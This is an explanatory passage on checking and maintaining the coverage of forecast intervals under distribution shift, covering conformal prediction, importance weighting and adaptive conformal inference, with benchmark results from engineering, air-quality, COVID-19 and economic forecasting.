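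The same split works for the temperature forecaster, who in effect gives a probability of 0.9 every day that the temperature will be at or below the predicted quantile. Miscalibration is again zero, and the grouping term is 0.08² = 0.0064, because the actual probability is always 0.08 away from 0.9.

### Finding the groups where coverage fails

The simplest check is to calculate coverage separately for each group and report the lowest value, the worst-group coverage. For the temperature forecaster, it is 0.82. With many small groups, however, the lowest value will be low by chance. If 20 groups each have 50 independent cases and a true coverage of 0.90, the lowest observed coverage will be 0.81 on average.

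The average absolute gap between each group's coverage and the target is less sensitive to chance error in any one group. For calm and stormy days, this average is 0.08. The analyst still has to choose the groups, and a bad choice can hide the problem. Grouping the days by weekday, for example, would show correct coverage in every group.

Much recent work on this problem concerns conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set the width of its intervals. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the analyst sets aside some cases for calibration and measures the distance between each prediction and its outcome. With 99 such cases, the 90% interval for a new case extends the 90th smallest distance on either side of the prediction. Average coverage is guaranteed to be at least 90% if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no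 statistical difference. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* that no method can guarantee exactly correct coverage for every input without further assumptions, so analysts have to use data to check how coverage varies across inputs.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn this check into a prediction problem:

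1. Record for each test case whether the outcome fell inside the interval.
2. Train a classifier to predict this from the inputs.
3. Compare its score, on cases it has not trained on, with the score of a constant forecast equal to the nominal coverage.

If coverage is right for every input, no classifier can be expected to beat the constant forecast. In the temperature example, a classifier that recognises storms would forecast coverage of 0.98 and 0.82 and lower the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.0836. This improvement of 0.0064 is the grouping term. With a different score, the improvement equals the average gap of 0.08. The method may understate the problem if a poor classifier misses some of the pattern, but it never overstates it, apart from sampling error.

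Braun and colleagues found that modern classifiers detect failures much more effectively than fixed groups. They also examined worst-slab coverage, the lowest coverage in any slice of the input space containing at least a set share of the cases. When samples are small, searching through many slices makes coverage look worse than it is, as with the 20 groups.

Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier to estimate coverage for each case, then correct its probabilities with isotonic regression. They report the average shortfall in coverage separately from the average excess. Both are 0.04 for the temperature forecaster, because coverage is 0.08 too low on half of the days and 0.08 too high on the other half. Separating them helps someone who can tolerate unnecessarily wide intervals on calm days but not missed extremes in storms. Neither method can find a group that the inputs do not identify,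 so both would find no coverage error if the dataset had no information about storms.

### When the mix of inputs changes

If the share of stormy days rises from 50% to 80%, the temperature forecaster's coverage falls to

0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.85,

although nothing has changed on either kind of day. This is covariate shift: the inputs have a new distribution, but the distribution of outcomes for any given input is the same. In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, give seasonal fluctuations and sensor replacement as typical causes of covariate shift, and outside interventions as a cause of concept shift. The two often occur together.

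The overreacting forecaster, who predicts a mean of 2X instead of X and a variance of 2 instead of 1, also loses calibration under covariate shift. The forecast error is the noise minus X, so if the standard deviation of X doubles from 1 to 2, the error variance rises from 2 to 1 + 4 = 5. The predicted 0.9-quantile is still 1.81 above 2X, so its coverage falls to Φ(1.81/√5) = 0.79.

| Predicted distribution | Coverage at 0.9 if the standard deviation of X halves | If it stays the same | If it doubles |
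|---|---|---|---|
| Mean X, variance 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean 2X, variance 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Mean 0, variance 2 every day | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The forecaster in the first row is calibrated given the input. Its coverage is 0.90 at every value of X, so its overall coverage stays at 0.90 however often each value occurs. The other two have the correct coverage only on average over X, and that average depends on how often each value occurs.

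Correcting the overreacting forecaster with a conditional quantile diagram drawn before the change would have kept the forecasts calibrated afterwards. The correction turns the predicted 0.9-quantile into X + 1.28, which is right for every X. This works because X can be recovered from the predicted value. The long-run forecaster in the last row, who always predicts the same value, already has a perfect conditional diagram, as does the forecaster who ignores storms. Conditional calibration on the predicted value therefore does not guarantee calibration under covariate shift.

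A change in the inputs does not always reduce coverage. Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, give the example of a model whose error is exactly one unit for every input. An interval that extends one unit on each side of the prediction still covers the outcomes even if all the new inputs are far from the old ones. But a forecaster can't confirm this from past cases alone if none of them resembles the new ones.

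### When the relation between input and outcome changes

Concept shift can make forecasts miscalibrated even if the forecaster knows X and issues the previously correct distribution. If temperatures become 1 degree higher at every value of X, coverage of the predicted 0.9-quantile falls to 0.61, and only 16% of temperatures are at or below the predicted median. If the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 2.5 instead, coverage is 0.79 at level 0.9 and 0.21 at level 0.1. The record before the change is the same in both cases, and would be the same if no change were coming, so no diagram drawn from it can distinguish between the three.

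A diagram drawn after the change shows bias in the first case and overconfidence in the second, but not the cause. The curve for the increased noise is identical at every level to the overreacting forecaster's curve after the standard deviation of X doubles. Wider distributions would correct for the increased noise, whereas the overreacting forecaster should react less to X.

Conditional quantile diagrams would distinguish these two forecasters, because the curve is parallel to the diagonal for the first and has a slope of one half for the second. The diagrams would not show whether storms had become more frequent or more violent. Coverage would be about 0.85 whether the share of stormy days rose to 80% or stayed at 50% while coverage on those days fell to 0.72. Only separate figures for calm and stormy days would show which had happened.

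Rule changes are a common source of concept shift. Mai and Kang (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, forecast enrolment in Vietnamese degree programmes, each of which has an official quota. In 2024, 62.8% of the programmes that had also run the year before enrolled exactly their quota. In 2025 the government replaced separate early-admission rounds with a single round, and the share fell to 10.4%. Coverage of the 90% forecast intervals fell from 89.3% to 74.6%. The 89.3% comes from universities held out within the same year, so some of the drop in coverage may reflect ordinary differences between years.

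### A benchmark with increasing shift

The most detailed recent evidence on forecasts of quantities comes from engineering. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven public datasets. They fitted and tuned every method using only data from the original conditions, then tested it in three settings:

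- **No shift:** a random split of the original data.
- **Soft shift:** the test cases are concentrated at one end of a variable, such as the age of concrete, but overlap with the original cases.
- **Hard shift:** the original data contain few or no cases like the test cases. For example, the models learned a power plant's output from the coolest 75% of hours and predicted it for the hottest 25%.

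The table shows seven of the methods, with coverage averaged over the datasets. Width is a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Deep ensemble of neural networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
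| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Without shift, every conformal method had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under soft shift, average coverage fell modestly for most methods, but coverage in the worst group was usually 0.05 to 0.10 below the average. On three datasets, the groups were ranges of the shifted variable, so the worst group was the one furthest from the original data.

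Under hard shift, mean coverage ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 across the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Coverage also varied widely between datasets. The conformal Gaussian process covered every outcome on the concrete dataset but only 32% on the yacht hull resistance dataset. Across the 11 methods, mean coverage was 0.46 on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 0.81 on the other two.

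One cause of the failures was that tree-based models predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. In a dataset on the heating of buildings, the models were trained only on buildings with at most 25% glazing. For buildings with 40% glazing, the quantile regression forest predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the same as at 25%. The actual average was 25.4, and the forest's intervals covered 2% of outcomes. Calibrating the trees with conformal prediction barely helped, because the correction was based on buildings for which the predictions were already about right.

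Gaussian processes, which infer a smooth function from the training cases, give wider intervals for inputs farther from those cases. How quickly the intervals widen depends on an assumption about the function's smoothness, which can't be checked far from the training cases using the original data. On a dataset about ship turbines, one choice of this assumption gave intervals with perfect coverage, but they were useless because they were twice as wide as the entire range of outcomes.

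### The air-quality sensor in winter

One dataset in the benchmark comes from a low-cost sensor beside a road in an Italian city, next to a certified instrument that measured carbon monoxide. Using data from March to November 2004, the models learned to convert the sensor's signals into carbon monoxide concentrations. Lawal and colleagues then tested them on 2,573 hours of data from 1 December onwards.

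By winter, cold weather and ageing of the sensor had changed the relation between its signals and the actual concentration, even though at most 1.6% of the winter values of any single input were outside the earlier range. From December to March, monthly coverage of the 95% intervals was between 0.69 and 0.74 for the Gaussian process, 0.77 and 0.84 for the deep ensemble, and 0.86 and 0.93 for conformalised quantile regression. On hours held out from the earlier months, it had been between 0.93 and 0.97.

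Coverage was already low in December and stayed low, so a diagram for the earlier months would have given no warning. The monthly figures come from a single run of each model but agree with the averages over five runs.

### New sources and new images

Even without a change over time, a random split can make predictions look more reliable than they are if the data contain related cases. Lawal and colleagues showed this with data in which each jet engine appears in many rows. Coverage on new engines was 0.90 when they calibrated split conformal prediction on rows from engines used to train the model, and 0.96 when they set aside whole engines for calibration. The model's errors are smaller on engines it was trained on, so intervals based on those errors are too narrow for new engines.

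Volkov and colleagues found a larger effect in predictions of the tensile strength of steel. They compared the coverage of nominal 90% intervals when they held out random records, whole steel grades, whole steel families or entire data sources.

| Held out for testing | Coverage | Mean width (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Grades | 83.1% | 357 |
| Families | 76.1% | 385 |
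| Sources | 37.6% | 412 |

The intervals for new sources were only 9% wider than those for random records, but their coverage was less than half as high. Someone buying steel from a new supplier would therefore learn little from the diagram for random records.

The best-known early study of classifier calibration under shift is by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who tested image classifiers and other models. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues found the same problem in newer models for satellite and aerial images (*Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts*, 2026). On two datasets, the expected calibration error of models pretrained on such images averaged 0.023 on clear images and 0.44 under severe simulated cloud. Neither temperature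 scaling nor ensembles prevented this increase. A Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

### COVID-19 cases through three surges

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Even on average, most teams' 95% intervals covered too few outcomes (the worst covered only 23%), and no team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% at any geographical scale.

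Coverage was worst when the epidemic was changing quickly. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the Forecast Hub's ensemble, generally among the most reliable models, had coverage below 50% for its one-week-ahead forecasts for states and territories. The ensemble often predicted that cases might rise or fall, but not how fast. In the last set of forecasts the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published, in December 2021, most locations' case counts were outside the 95% intervals at every horizon.

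Lopez and colleagues also sorted the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and low phases. They compared the phases by weighted interval score, which is based on pinball losses at several quantile levels, rather than by coverage. Most models did better in the peak and low phases than in the rising and falling ones. A baseline that always predicted no change beat many of them in the rising and falling phases because its intervals were wide.

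Averages over the whole period can also mislead when teams forecast different weeks. Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at every geographical scale, but that team stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. A fair comparison of coverage would use only the weeks that all teams forecast. Changes in testing and reporting may also have made forecasting harder, although leaving out weeks with revised or unusual data did not change the main findings about the scores.

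Forecasts of deaths were generally more reliable than forecasts of cases, since a rise in cases gives advance warning of a rise in deaths. Case forecasts have no comparably clear early signal, but a forecaster can estimate the current phase and use wider intervals when cases are changing quickly.

### Diagrams by group and over time

An analyst can draw separate diagrams for calm and stormy days, or for each phase of an epidemic, but must know which groups matter and have enough cases in each. If the days are independent, coverage of 0.82 on 100 stormy days is 2.7 standard errors below 0.9. On 25 stormy days, the same coverage is only 1.3 standard errors below and could easily be due to chance.

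A rolling diagram uses only the most recent cases, such as the last 50 days, and drops the oldest day as each new one is added. This works only if conditions change slowly enough for those days to represent the present. A shorter window shows changes sooner but gives noisier results.

| Window | Usual range if coverage is still 0.9 | Days until average observed coverage leaves that range |
|---|---|---|
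| 50 days | 0.82–0.98 | about 21 |
| 200 days | 0.86–0.94 | about 42 |

Volkov and colleagues suggest 85% as a possible alarm threshold for 90% intervals, but they did not measure its false alarm rate. If cases are independent, a calibrated forecaster's observed coverage falls below 85% about 12% of the time with a 50-case window and about 1% of the time with a 200-case window. An alarm also does not show which kind of shift has occurred.

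The delay is longer for forecasts made further ahead. A check on four-week-ahead forecasts can include only forecasts made at least four weeks ago. Huang and colleagues warn that a model updated with delayed outcomes may adapt to conditions that have already passed. They therefore recommend updating cautiously and also checking for changes in the inputs, which are available immediately.

### Reweighting past cases

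Changes in the inputs can be useful before any new outcomes arrive. If storms become more frequent, the analyst can give past stormy days more weight in the coverage diagram. The importance weight of a case is how common its input is now divided by how common it was before. When the share of storms rises from 50% to 80%, calm days receive a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and stormy days 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted coverage is

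(0.4 × 0.98 + 1.6 × 0.82) / 2 = 0.85,

which is exactly the coverage to expect under the new conditions.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same weights to choose the interval width. For the temperature forecaster, who predicts a single quantile, the equivalent correction increases the amount added to the median from 2.05 to 2.59 degrees. Average coverage over the new mix of days returns to 0.90, but coverage is 0.995 on calm days and 0.88 on stormy ones.

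The method assumes that the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, that the past data include inputs like the new ones, and that the weights are correct. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100 calm and 100 stormy days, this gives 200²/272 ≈ 147, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 147 equally weighted days.

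If very few past cases resemble the new one, the method gives an infinitely wide interval, which rules out no values. This happens because the new case has its own weight but an unknown error, which the method treats as infinitely large. A 95% interval becomes infinitely wide when the new case has more than 5% of the total weight.

In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, weighted conformalised quantile regression gave no interval for 85% of cases under hard shift, averaged over the datasets. On the five extrapolation datasets the average was 98%, which was appropriate because the past data contained no comparable cases. But on the concrete dataset the method still gave intervals for 3% of cases, and these covered only 67% of outcomes, although this figure is based on about eight cases per run.

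For the winter air-quality sensor, the method gave no answer in 68% of cases and covered the true value in 95% of the rest. The theory does not guarantee coverage this high, because weights based on the inputs cannot correct for a change in the relation between signal and concentration.

Under soft shift, weighting raised mean coverage on six datasets from 0.91 to 0.95 and worst-group coverage from 0.83 to 0.92, counting only the cases for which it gave a finite interval. It gave no finite interval for 76% of the cases on the yacht dataset, where the effective sample size was just 7. Small samples were the main obstacle, since the share of cases without a finite interval across the six datasets was 28% with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

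### A limit on the loss of coverage

Barber and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result for conformal prediction that doesn't require the analyst to know what kind of shift has occurred. According to the summary in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026), coverage can fall short of the nominal level by at most a weighted total-variation distance between the past data and the new case. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

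In simplified form, the limit on the loss is a sum over past cases, where each case contributes its weight multiplied by a distance that measures how much swapping it with the new case would change the distribution of the data. If this distance is 0 for the recent half of the cases and 0.2 for the older half, equal weights limit the loss to about 0.1. Giving the older half only a quarter of the total weight lowers the limit to 0.05. This supports giving more weight to recent cases, although doing so reduces the effective sample size.

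In practice, the distances are unknown because they depend on the distribution of outcomes that have not yet occurred. An analyst can use the result to judge which data are likely to help, but can't use it to guarantee the coverage of tomorrow's forecast without another way to bound the size of the change.

### Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes the next interval wider after a miss and slightly narrower after a hit. If the target miss rate is α and the method is currently using αₜ, the next value is

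αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, αₜ falls by 0.018 after each miss and rises by 0.002 after each hit. One miss and nine hits therefore cancel out. A larger γ reacts faster to change but makes the width less stable.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T forecasts,

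observed miss rate − α = (α₁ − α at step T + 1) / (γT).

The method gives an infinite interval, which can't miss, when αₜ is 0 or below, and an empty interval, which always misses, when αₜ is 1 or above. These rules keep αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ, so the difference between the observed miss rate and the target shrinks towards zero as T grows. With γ = 0.02 and a starting value of 0.1, the observed miss rate after 1,000 forecasts is within 4.6 percentage points of the target for any data.

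The guarantee holds under any type of shift, but it requires outcomes to keep arriving and applies only to average coverage over time. For example, intervals that are infinite on nine days out of ten and empty on the tenth have exactly 90% coverage. If storms come in long spells, adaptation can make the intervals too narrow on the first stormy days and too wide on the first calm days afterwards, even if average coverage is correct.

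Oancea compared several methods of producing 90% intervals on 48 economic series, including inflation in the 27 EU countries and the euro area. Split conformal prediction kept using the original calibration data, while the rolling version used recent data.

| Method | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage of any series | Series with coverage below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.781 | 0.524 | 22 |
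| Rolling | 0.841 | 0.655 | 16 |
| Adaptive | 0.884 | 0.795 | 1 |
| Strongly adaptive | 0.868 | 0.750 | 5 |
| Fully adaptive | 0.883 | 0.808 | 0 |
| Oancea's weighted and adaptive method | 0.890 | 0.807 | 0 |

The fully adaptive method combines several step sizes, and the strongly adaptive one is designed to perform well over every stretch of time. Oancea's method also gives more weight to past periods that resemble the present. On 32 of the 48 series, the strongly adaptive method had the best interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses. But its coverage was below 0.85 on 20 series, compared with 10 for Oancea's method, which had wider intervals.

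During the inflation surge of 2021–23, the fully adaptive method lost coverage in Germany and Romania because it widened its intervals only after outcomes had started to fall outside them. Oancea's method reacted sooner because the inputs already differed from those of earlier years. The 48 series provide weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the 28 inflation series all cover the same surge.
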